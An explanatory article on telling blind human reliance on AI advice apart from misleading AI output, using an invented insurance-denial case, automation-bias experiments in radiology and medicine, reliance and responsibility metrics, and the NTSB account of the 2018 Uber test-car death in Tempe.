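# Blind reliance or misleading AI advice: how decision logs, audit tools and oversight roles let investigators tell

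## What a record of a joint decision must show

Many organisations let an AI system prepare a decision and leave the last step to a person. The system scores a job applicant, summarises a medical file or recommends that an insurer refuse a claim, and an employee accepts, changes or rejects the result. When the decision turns out to be wrong, investigators, such as the organisation's own auditors, a regulator, an accident board or a court, have to explain how the person and the system reached it together. The organisation may have to change training or workloads if staff approve recommendations without looking, but somebody has to repair the system if it gives staff misleading information.

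Both explanations often fit the same facts. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system whose doctors use a language model to draft their visit notes. Some months after the launch, the patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups for patients with abnormal test results. In many of these cases the doctor had used the assistant. The office wants to know whether the assistant left out recommendations or the doctors relied too much on its default plans. It can find out only from records, and Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many organisations the relevant records are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

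Blind following means accepting an AI output without doing the checks that the person's role required and the circumstances allowed. A misleading output gives a false picture through a false statement, an omission or unwarranted confidence. Automation bias, an older term from psychology, is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people "use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People with this bias make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

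A single decision does not reveal a tendency. An employee who approves a recommendation within seconds may trust the system too much, or she may have three hundred files to clear by the evening. Investigators can establish what she did more easily than why. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) likewise treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. They used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that reported incidents of overreliance rose as AI spread. Their criterion was reliance without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, which is close to blind following but leaves open whether the output would also have deceived a careful person.

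### One denial in two versions

In an invented case, a health insurer pays for a certain back operation only if the patient has muscle weakness from a damaged nerve. A neurologist finds this weakness in a patient and describes it in a letter, which the hospital attaches to the claim. The insurer's AI system writes a short summary of each claim and recommends payment or denial. It recommends denying this claim, a claims reviewer confirms the recommendation, and the insurer wrongly refuses to pay.

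In version A, the summary includes a note that the system has not processed the attached letter. The reviewer can open the letter with one click, and her instructions require her to read any attachment with such a note. She confirms after four seconds without opening it.

In version B, the system's summary of the letter lists the patient's pain, medication and scan results but omits her weakness. Reviewers cannot open the letter in the insurer's software. The reviewer studies the summary for three minutes, compares it with the conditions of the policy, finds no mention of weakness and confirms.

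The patient is refused either way. In version A, the recommendation was wrong but the summary disclosed the gap behind it, so the reviewer followed the system blindly. In version B, she did what she could with a misleading summary, and disciplining her would not protect the next patient from the same error.

### The five questions

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, works out the necessary contents of a decision record with a removal test: leave one answer out of an otherwise complete record, and ask what a reader can no longer do with it. That paper arrives at ten questions for institutional decisions in general. For the narrower task of telling version A from version B, the same test yields five:

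1. What did the AI system produce, from which input and in which version?
2. What did the software show the person?
3. What could the person check, and what did she check?
4. What did she think before the advice, and what after it?
5. Who had the duty and the power to stop the decision?

Without an answer to the first question, nobody can tell whether the weakness disappeared inside the AI system or never reached it, perhaps because the hospital forgot the attachment. The system's version matters because both the provider (who supplies it) and the deployer (who uses it) keep changing it. If investigators run the claim through the system again six months later, the summary may well mention the weakness. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from a chatbot needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were live at the time,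 and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix.

The second question is needed because the system's output can differ from what appears on the reviewer's screen. Software in between may shorten a summary or push a warning below the edge of the window. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) is a framework for deciding what organisations should record about automated decisions. It includes how users receive information among the things worth recording, along with the model's inputs and outputs. James Alan Miller of TechTarget, a trade publisher, gives the example of a recruiter who reads an AI summary of a job interview. The employer should be able to trace what the candidate said and what was lost in the summary.

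Version B depends on the first half of the third question. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation from an AI system helps a decision-maker only as far as it lets her verify the answer. In the paper's example, if a system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the claim by tracing it; without the path, she must solve the maze herself or take the claim on trust. Most explanations are less useful than the drawn path. A system that judges a film review to be positive may highlight the friendly phrases, which looks reassuring but proves little, because the review's verdict may be in a sentence the system did not highlight. The summary in version B has the same defect, because the reviewer cannot tell from it what it leaves out.

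Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the official workflow. An instruction to read attachments is not evidence that anybody reads them. A record that she opened the letter would rule out version A, but it would not prove that she read it.

The fourth question is what the person concluded before seeing the AI's advice. Suppose one reviewer reads a file, thinks the insurer should pay, and changes her mind when she sees the AI's recommendation to refuse. Another reviewer would have refused the claim anyway. Their final decisions match, but only the first reviewer gave way to the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the initial judgement to measure over-reliance, counting a case only if the person was right at first, the advice was wrong and the person then switched. Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly note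 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that studies that only count how often people agree with an AI system do not show how the advice influenced them.

An organisation that shows reviewers the AI's recommendation together with the file can never recover their initial judgement. Asking them afterwards is a poor substitute. American courts, as Brandes recounts, judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, captures the initial judgement by making reviewers complete their own assessment before it displays the AI's. It then sets the two side by side. But this means somebody does the full work on every file, which removes much of the reason for buying the system. An insurer might accept that for a sample of claims, but hardly for all of them.

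The fifth question concerns more than the reviewer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews decisions but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to do so properly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes testing for this by checking how long reviews take, how often reviewers reject or correct an output, and whether they may decide freely. It sensibly cautions that a high rate of corrections does not by itself show good oversight. In version B, the person who could have prevented the error was probably a manager who, months earlier, had approved a screen that did not show the letter.

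### The four findings

Investigators who have these answers can determine whether the output was misleading and whether the person made the check that her role required and her circumstances allowed. Combining the two gives four possible findings.

| | She made the check | She did not make the check |
|---|---|---|
| The output was wrong but not misleading | Reasonable reliance | Blind following (version A) |
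| The output was misleading | Misleading output that a reasonable check would have missed (version B) | Both failures together |

Small changes to the invented case produce the other two findings. If the neurologist's letter wrongly records no weakness because of a typing error, the system may reproduce the error accurately in its summary, and the reviewer may open the letter and find that the two agree. The denial is still wrong, but she relied on the system reasonably. Both the system and the reviewer have failed if the summary omits the weakness and she confirms after four seconds, even though the letter is one click away and her instructions require her to open it.

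In a harder variant of version B, the reviewer confirms the denial after only four seconds. Three minutes of study would not have revealed the error, because she had no access to the letter. Her employer may want to address her haste, but it did not contribute to the wrong denial, so the finding is still a misleading output.

The top row of the table depends on the distinction between wrong advice and misleading advice. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details. The AI system gives the same favourable forecast for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The forecast was wrong for the second borrower, but it wasn't misleading if it stated the risk honestly. Judging only by outcomes would mean that the loan officer was right to trust the first forecast and wrong to trust the second, although she could not tell the two cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to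 ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. If the person is right 60 per cent of the time and the system 99.999 per cent, an unsure person should accept the advice, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

This standard needs a limit, because otherwise a reviewer who knows that the system is nearly always right could approve everything unread, and version A would be excused. For an investigator, the reviewer's role sets that limit by restricting what she may leave to the system. The insurer told her to read the attachments that the system had not processed because its general accuracy doesn't show whether it is right about a claim with a missing document. If the deployer has never defined what a review consists of, it is much harder to distinguish reasonable reliance from blind following, and that is mostly the deployer's fault.

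An output can mislead even when each sentence in it is true. A system that marks every recommendation "high confidence" when a third of them are wrong misleads through that label alone. Language models make this problem common because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, they can present invented content as fluently and confidently as facts.

None of the four findings settles who must answer for the harm. In both versions the reviewer's click caused the refusal, in that the insurer would not have sent it without her. Cobbe and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, treat being answerable as a relationship between people or institutions, in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an employer, and may face consequences. One decision can involve several such relationships. In version B the reviewer may have nothing to answer for, while the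 insurer may have to justify the missing letter to a regulator and the provider may have to explain the omission to the insurer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets a similar limit. A check of the records can establish whether an action met a stated policy, but it leaves intent and legal responsibility open.

### Activity logs, decision logs and audit trails

Most business software keeps an activity log, a running list of logins, operations and approvals. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this an *audit log* and defines it as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. A decision log records, for each decision, what the AI received and produced and what the person saw and did. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that links decision logs to system versions, approvals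 and the people responsible. Definitions of "audit trail" vary. Under NIST's definition, the record need only be sufficient to reconstruct a sequence of events, while Ojewale and colleagues include approvals, waivers and owners. Miller uses the term for little more than an activity log and calls the richer record a "decision trail".

For version A, the insurer's activity log might show that the reviewer opened the claim at 10:14:03 and approved the denial at 10:14:07. For version B, it would show the approval at 10:17:03. Investigators could learn from either log who approved the denial and how long after opening the claim, but not what the summary contained, whether the letter existed, what she thought before she saw the recommendation, or whether she was free to refuse.

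The times can still mislead investigators. Four seconds suggest carelessness, but she may have read the letter on paper the day before. Three minutes suggest care, even if she had no access to the letter. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can point to a problem in the wrong place, and a log that holds only times and names can lead investigators to look for the fault in the reviewer. A decision log would mostly answer the first three questions, and the fourth if the software asked for an initial judgement. The audit trail provides the system version and most of the answer to the fifth question, as it connects the decision to release approvals, access rights and assigned duties.

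Investigators must interpret gaps carefully, even in a good log. Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which an AI agent sends an email that required prior approval, and the server's approval log for that hour has been lost. They do not report a violation, because approval may have been given even though no record of it survives. Instead, they return a verdict of "undecidable" and name the record that would have settled the question. The same holds for the neurologist's letter. If the log has no entry for opening it, either the reviewer never opened it or the software does not record openings, and investigators must rule out the second possibility before they find that she followed the AI's advice blindly.

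A complete form can also be empty or false. Brandes took three synthetic decision records, planted a single defect in each of 164 copies and ran them through an automatic check of the record's structure. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, which had defects such as blank answers or contradictory dates. No automatic check caught a record that was well formed but untrue. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Protecting a record against later alteration does not help if the entry was false from the start. A ticked box confirming that the reviewer has read the letter is therefore weak evidence. Investigators would do better with a second record that she and her department do not control, such as the document server's list of who opened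 the letter and when.

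## Experiments that measure how people follow wrong AI advice

Researchers choose beforehand which AI advice will be wrong, show it to many people and compare their decisions with those that people make on correct advice. This comparison approximates replaying a wrong decision with better advice to see whether the person would have decided differently, which an investigator cannot do. The results indicate how easily trained professionals go along with a wrong recommendation, and an organisation can use the same methods on its own staff.

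### The mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal findings to probable cancer. The screen also showed a category that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had set these suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

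| Readers | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America, whose journal published the experiment. An inexperienced reader typically chose the correct category for two or three of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, typically got five or six right. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, an error that can send healthy women for needless tests.

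The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can be susceptible to wrong advice, but it is a poor guide to how often they follow it in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. Radiologists may examine images more carefully when a patient's treatment depends on the reading, but they have less reason to do so when the system is nearly always right.

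The accuracy figures also don't show whether a reader who chose the wrong category followed the suggestion blindly, after only a glance at the image, or studied an ambiguous image carefully and was then swayed by the system. The software displayed its results with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, which may have made a wrong category look better supported than it was. Dratsch told RSNA that the team planned to use eye-tracking to learn more about how radiologists reach decisions with AI.

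### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with commercial AI software that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 cases that it had wrongly flagged.

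The software had missed 14 cancers. The readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of these cancers they found, fell from 71 per cent (ten cancers) without AI to 39 per cent (five or six) with it. These errors of omission are hard to find in a decision log because the software failed to mark the tumour, rather than giving a wrong recommendation that anybody could point to.

By contrast, the readers did better with AI on healthy cases that the software wrongly flagged. Their median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21 to 39 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did so with AI, although the software displayed three prompts, with suspicion scores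 of 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Some readers may have found those scores reassuring.

Eye tracking showed a much smaller change. On cases with a missed cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time that AuntMinnie gives for cases without prompts, the difference is less than one fixation. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), interpret it as reduced search effort. That may be part of the explanation, especially if the missing fixation would have landed on the tumour. But the readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found before, while looking at the images nearly as much. Some of them probably saw the suspicious area and judged it differently because the software had not marked it. If so, even a perfect record of where a reader looked would not fully show whether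 she had checked.

The study has clear limits. All ten readers worked without AI first, so the study can't separate the software's effect from any other change in how they read between the two rounds. The readers had little experience with AI support, and the researchers tested only one product.

False alarms can do more harm when the readers are less experienced. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries), with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that long experience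 makes readers immune to wrong AI advice, and such advice did affect the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

Advice from a language model is often harder to check than a mark on an image, because the doctor has to reason through the case again. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors with the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. Both groups saw the same cases, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the gap. Sánchez notes that the trial does not show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken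 it.

About 70 per cent of the doctors in that trial consulted ChatGPT. When advice is optional, no one can claim that a person followed it without a log showing that she opened it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested a remedy with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating, based on the average of three language models' ratings. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The same recommendations can therefore lead to better or worse decisions depending on what the software displays beside them, and investigators who have only the model's output will miss this.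 The traffic light is itself AI advice, though, and a green light next to a wrong recommendation would make the output more misleading.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

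### Recording the judgement before the advice

None of the results so far measures how often a person abandoned a correct opinion because of the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study with trainee radiologists, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but the trainee might have made the same mistake without the AI.

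The two-step method removes this ambiguity:

1. The person studies the case without advice and enters an initial judgement, which the software stores.
2. The software displays the AI's advice.
3. The person enters a final decision, and may keep or change the initial judgement.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this kind of sequence. The method shows whether a person changed her mind after getting the advice, but not why, and she may have had good reasons.

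Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this method to define two ratios. They call reliance appropriate when a person can tell right advice from wrong advice and acts accordingly. This takes two measurements, one for cases where the AI is right and one for cases where it is wrong, because someone who always follows the AI, or always ignores it, will do well on one of them.

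*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, out of all those in which her initial judgement was wrong and the advice was right.

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she kept her initial judgement, out of all those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose a reviewer makes 200 yes-or-no decisions with the two-step method:

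| Before the final decision | Cases | What she did | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was wrong, the AI was right | 40 | Switched in 30, kept her answer in 10 | Relative AI reliance: 30/40 = 0.75 |
| She was right, the AI was wrong | 20 | Held firm in 6, switched in 14 | Relative self-reliance: 6/20 = 0.30 |
| She and the AI agreed | 140 | Confirmed the shared answer | None |

The 140 cases of agreement can't be used to measure her reliance, because she would presumably have made the same decision without the AI. But they do inflate cruder statistics, such as how often her final decision matches the AI's advice, which is 184 of the 200 cases (the 140 plus 30 and 14 switches), or 92 per cent. A manager who sees only that figure might suspect that she approves everything, although she overruled the system in 16 of the 60 disagreements.

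When she and the AI disagreed, she switched to the AI's answer in 75 per cent of the cases in which it was right and 70 per cent of those in which it was wrong, so she could barely tell good advice from bad.

If she and the AI were both right in 130 of the 140 cases where they agreed and both wrong in the other 10, her initial judgements were right in 150 of the 200 cases, the AI's advice in 170 and her final decisions in 166. She did better with the AI than she would have done alone, but always following its advice would have been slightly more accurate still. Her low self-reliance therefore does not show that she should have trusted herself more, and it matters little to an employer who cares only about the error rate. It is a serious problem if the employer relies on her to catch the AI's errors, because she accepted 14 of the 20 that she had initially avoided.

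### The costs of asking first

Asking reviewers for an initial judgement changes the behaviour that the experiment measures. A reviewer who must answer first has to open the file, which she might otherwise have skipped. She may also defend her answer because she has already written it down. Either effect would make the test show less reliance than her ordinary work. Designers use similar steps to reduce overreliance, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, list "forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice, among the known measures against it. The test could also overstate reliance. If the reviewer knows that advice is coming, she may enter a careless guess and start thinking only afterwards, so that her switches look like deference to the AI.

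Even an honest initial judgement may not be independent of the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* reports an experiment in which 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI tool had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. After registering their plan, the researchers observed that repeated use of a tool could influence people's estimates before they saw its next piece of advice, so they added the order of the cases to their analysis. Similarly, a claims reviewer who has worked for a year with a system that readily refuses back operations may have learned to refuse them herself. Her initial judgement would then agree with the AI, and the two-step method would class the case as uninformative about reliance.

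Laboratory results do not establish how professionals behave either. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI. An insurer that wants to know how its reviewers rely on its AI system has to measure this directly.

If the insurer asked for an initial judgement on a random sample of claims, few of those claims would help measure relative self-reliance, which depends only on cases where the reviewer was initially right and the AI was wrong. A reviewer who handles 60 claims a day for 210 days a year, with 2 per cent in the sample, would enter about 250 initial judgements a year. If a tenth of them were such cases, as in the worked example, only about 25 a year would count. There would be fewer with a more accurate AI.

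### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence on AI Systems with Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes reliance drills, which test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. Because such mistakes are rare, the organisation deliberately adds wrong advice to live work and records who notices. Many companies already test their staff this way with fake phishing emails.

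The invented insurer could take old claims whose correct outcomes are undisputed, attach a wrong recommendation to each and slip them into the reviewers' queues. The planted errors would have to resemble mistakes the system makes, because an absurd recommendation tests only whether reviewers are paying any attention. The software must stop planted denials from reaching patients, and the insurer needs to test this safeguard before the first drill. The decision log must also mark each of these claims as a drill, or someone reading it years later may mistake the planted error for one of the system's own.

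A drill tests different things depending on the kind of error the insurer plants. A drill modelled on version A shows whether a reviewer skips a check she could have made. In a drill modelled on version B, reviewers can't catch the error from what is on the screen. If they all miss the error, the fault is in the insurer's software, and more training would waste money.

If the insurer does not record reviewers' initial judgements, its drills share a weakness with the mammography experiment, because a reviewer who accepts a planted error might have made the same mistake alone. The insurer can reduce this doubt by giving the same file, without any recommendation, to several of her colleagues. If nearly all of them decide it correctly, the wrong advice is the more likely cause of her mistake.

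The results can also mislead. A reviewer who catches 6 of 20 planted errors has a success rate of 30 per cent, but with so few drills her true rate could plausibly be between about 15 and 52 per cent. More drills would narrow the range, but they would also make wrong advice more common than usual. Reviewers who meet planted errors every day will watch for them, so their results will look better than their usual work. They may also come to distrust sound recommendations. If drills lead to punishment, staff will put their effort into spotting the drills.

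Drills do not measure how often the AI is wrong, so an organisation that tests only its staff will tend to find them at fault. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who recommends that each hospital also regularly test its AI system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. She warns that even experienced radiologists who have grown used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Sánchez suggests also tracking how often clinicians overrule the system and how well they perform without it, though these indicators are still untested.

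### From habits to a single case

A reviewer who failed 14 of 20 drills has a habit of following the AI, but she may still have read the file carefully in the case under investigation. A colleague with a perfect record may have been careless that day. Ratios and drills can make an explanation of a single decision more plausible, but investigators also have to establish what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

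*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) expresses this question mathematically using structural causal models, in which each variable has a rule that determines its value from the others. In counterfactual attribution, investigators first use the record to establish the circumstances of the actual case. They then change what one party did, keep the other circumstances as they were, and work out the result under the same rules.

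The insurer's refusal to pay for the back operation needs only a small model. In version A, where the reviewer could open the neurologist's letter, the rule for payment is:

*The insurer pays if the summary mentions the muscle weakness or the reviewer reads the letter.*

Neither happened, and the insurer refused. If the reviewer reads the letter in the model, the insurer pays. In version B, where the software blocked access to the letter, the rule is shorter:

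*The insurer pays if the summary mentions the muscle weakness.*

The result here would have been the same however diligent the reviewer was. Only a better summary, or software that opens the letter, would have led to payment.

In Version A, the refusal would have been prevented either by a summary that mentioned the weakness or by the reviewer's missing check. The counterfactual test alone cannot distinguish between these two causes, so Qi and colleagues also consider what each party should have known. They base the finding of blind following on this, because the note and the reviewer's instructions both pointed her to the letter. The causal model only confirms that the missing check mattered.

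In real cases the rules are uncertain. Even if the reviewer had opened the letter, she might have missed the sentence about the weakness. If her colleagues find such a sentence nine times out of ten, investigators can estimate that a proper check would have had about a 90 per cent chance of preventing the refusal. Drills are a good source for such estimates. But the estimate is based on other people's behaviour, and no record can show what this reviewer would have done with a letter she never opened.

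Whether wrong advice is found to have contributed to harm can also depend on what investigators compare it with. Suppose a reviewer initially decided to refuse a valid claim, and the AI wrongly recommended refusal as well. She would have refused the claim without any advice, but might have paid it if the AI had given correct advice. The AI therefore made no difference compared with no advice, but may have contributed to the harm compared with correct advice. If the insurer bought the system to catch reviewers' mistakes, correct advice is the fairer comparison. Investigators should state which comparison they used, because otherwise two teams with the same log can reach opposite findings without seeing why.

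### Responsibility as a share of entropy

Another approach asks how much the person adds to the decisions at all. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, take their measure from information theory, where entropy expresses how uncertain an outcome is. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For two possible outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the formula is:

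*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

In its simplest form, the measure divides the entropy of the person's action given the automation's output by the total entropy of her action:

*responsibility* = *H*(action | output) / *H*(action)

The numerator is the uncertainty about her action that remains after an observer learns the system's advice. The measure is 0 if the advice lets the observer predict her action perfectly, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

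If a system raises an alert in half of all cases and an operator follows its output 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it raises an alert, she intervenes in half of all cases. The total entropy of her action is then 1 bit. For an observer who knows the system's output, the operator's two possible actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the formula gives 0.47 bits. Her share of responsibility is therefore about 0.47. It falls to about 0.08 if she follows the system 99 per cent of the time, and to 0 if she always follows it.

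These figures are averages over many decisions, so they describe a working arrangement, and investigators cannot use them to apportion blame for one refused claim. They also depend on how common alerts are. If the system raises an alert in only a tenth of cases and the operator still follows it 90 per cent of the time, her action is easier to predict even without knowing the output. The total entropy drops to 0.68 bits and the measure rises to about 0.69, although she defers to the system as often as before. Comparing two departments by this number alone would therefore be a mistake.

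A high score also does not indicate good judgement. An operator who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1. An operator who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0, because an observer can predict her decisions perfectly.

The blind follower also scores 0, but she may still be to blame for contributing nothing. Douer and Meyer's measure captures what a person contributes, while blame depends on what her role required her to contribute and whether she was able to. If employers used the score to assign blame, a reviewer could protect herself by checking fewer files, because each skipped check would lower her score.

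A careful reviewer can also score 0. She may read every letter and find that the system was right each time, or the software may hide the letters from her, as in version B, leaving her no grounds to disagree. To distinguish these reviewers from one who follows the system blindly, investigators need to know what each reviewer could check and what she did check. A score near 0 for a whole department still shows that the final human step hardly changes the decisions, and an employer who presents that step as a safeguard should have to explain its purpose.

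The explanation may lie in how the employer rewards the work. Holstein and colleagues show that a perfectly rational person will sometimes accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than she is. Let *P*_AI be the probability that the AI is right and *P*_H the probability that she is right if she does the work herself. A correct decision earns her a reward γ, a wrong one costs her a penalty β, and doing the work takes effort worth λ. She does best for herself by accepting the advice whenever:

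*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent. If the reward and the penalty are each worth 1 and the effort 0.2, she should accept any advice that is at least 80 per cent likely to be right. Accepting the AI's advice earns her 0.70 on average, and doing the work herself earns her 0.60. The insurer gets more wrong decisions, but she has no reason to care unless it raises her penalty for errors or makes checking easier. A daily quota of claims makes checking harder, because each check takes time she needs to meet the quota.

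Holstein and colleagues tested whether bonuses could reduce overreliance on AI advice among 180 people who had to identify objects in distorted pictures. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus whenever they solved a picture correctly without accepting the AI's advice. For a third group, the bonus was 6 pence but applied only to pictures on which the AI's confidence was low. This selective bonus reduced overreliance and improved the results of people and AI together. The bonus for every picture led participants to chase the extra money at the expense of accuracy. Pay rules and quotas are therefore relevant evidence when investigators judge whether a reviewer's circumstances allowed a proper check.

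## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system and was testing it on public roads, so Uber was both the system's provider and its deployer. Rafaela Vasquez, an employee in the driver's seat, was the overseer and had to watch the road and take control in an emergency.

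The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. It looks for causes and does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) compares what the driving system detected with where Vasquez was looking, almost second by second.

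### The records and who held them

Uber gave the investigators the driving system's log, video from a camera that faced Vasquez, and data from a tablet on which she received messages from the system and reported unusual events. A company under investigation is not an ideal source for such records, and access to the car's data was disputed in the later trial over Tesla's Autopilot. In Tempe, the investigators could check part of Uber's log against data from Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had separately recorded the car's movements for several seconds around the impact. The two sets of data matched. The modules did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the NTSB depended on Uber for that information.

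Another record came from outside both companies. The Tempe police obtained Vasquez's account records from the providers of the video-streaming applications on her personal phone.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
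| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay where it is | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
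| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because Vasquez has taken over | Turns the steering wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, as it did repeatedly with Herzberg. The sensors therefore tracked her for about four seconds before the software placed her even partly in the car's lane.

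By the time the system recognised the emergency, it could have prevented the collision only by braking harder than its design limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such cases the software delayed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not warn her. After the delay, it could brake as hard as its limit allowed only if this would avoid the collision altogether, not if it would merely make the impact less severe. It therefore sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

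The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 miles per hour before the alert as it approached a junction where its route included a right turn. Someone who looked only at the speeds in the log could mistake this slowing for a response to Herzberg.

Aligning the two records also helps to explain why Vasquez steered. She looked up well before the alert, so the sound probably did not draw her attention back to the road. She turned the wheel less than two tenths of a second after the alert, which suggests that she was reacting to what she saw. The NTSB gives the times of her glances only to about a second, which is precise enough to establish that she looked down for some five seconds but not to settle a dispute over tenths of a second.

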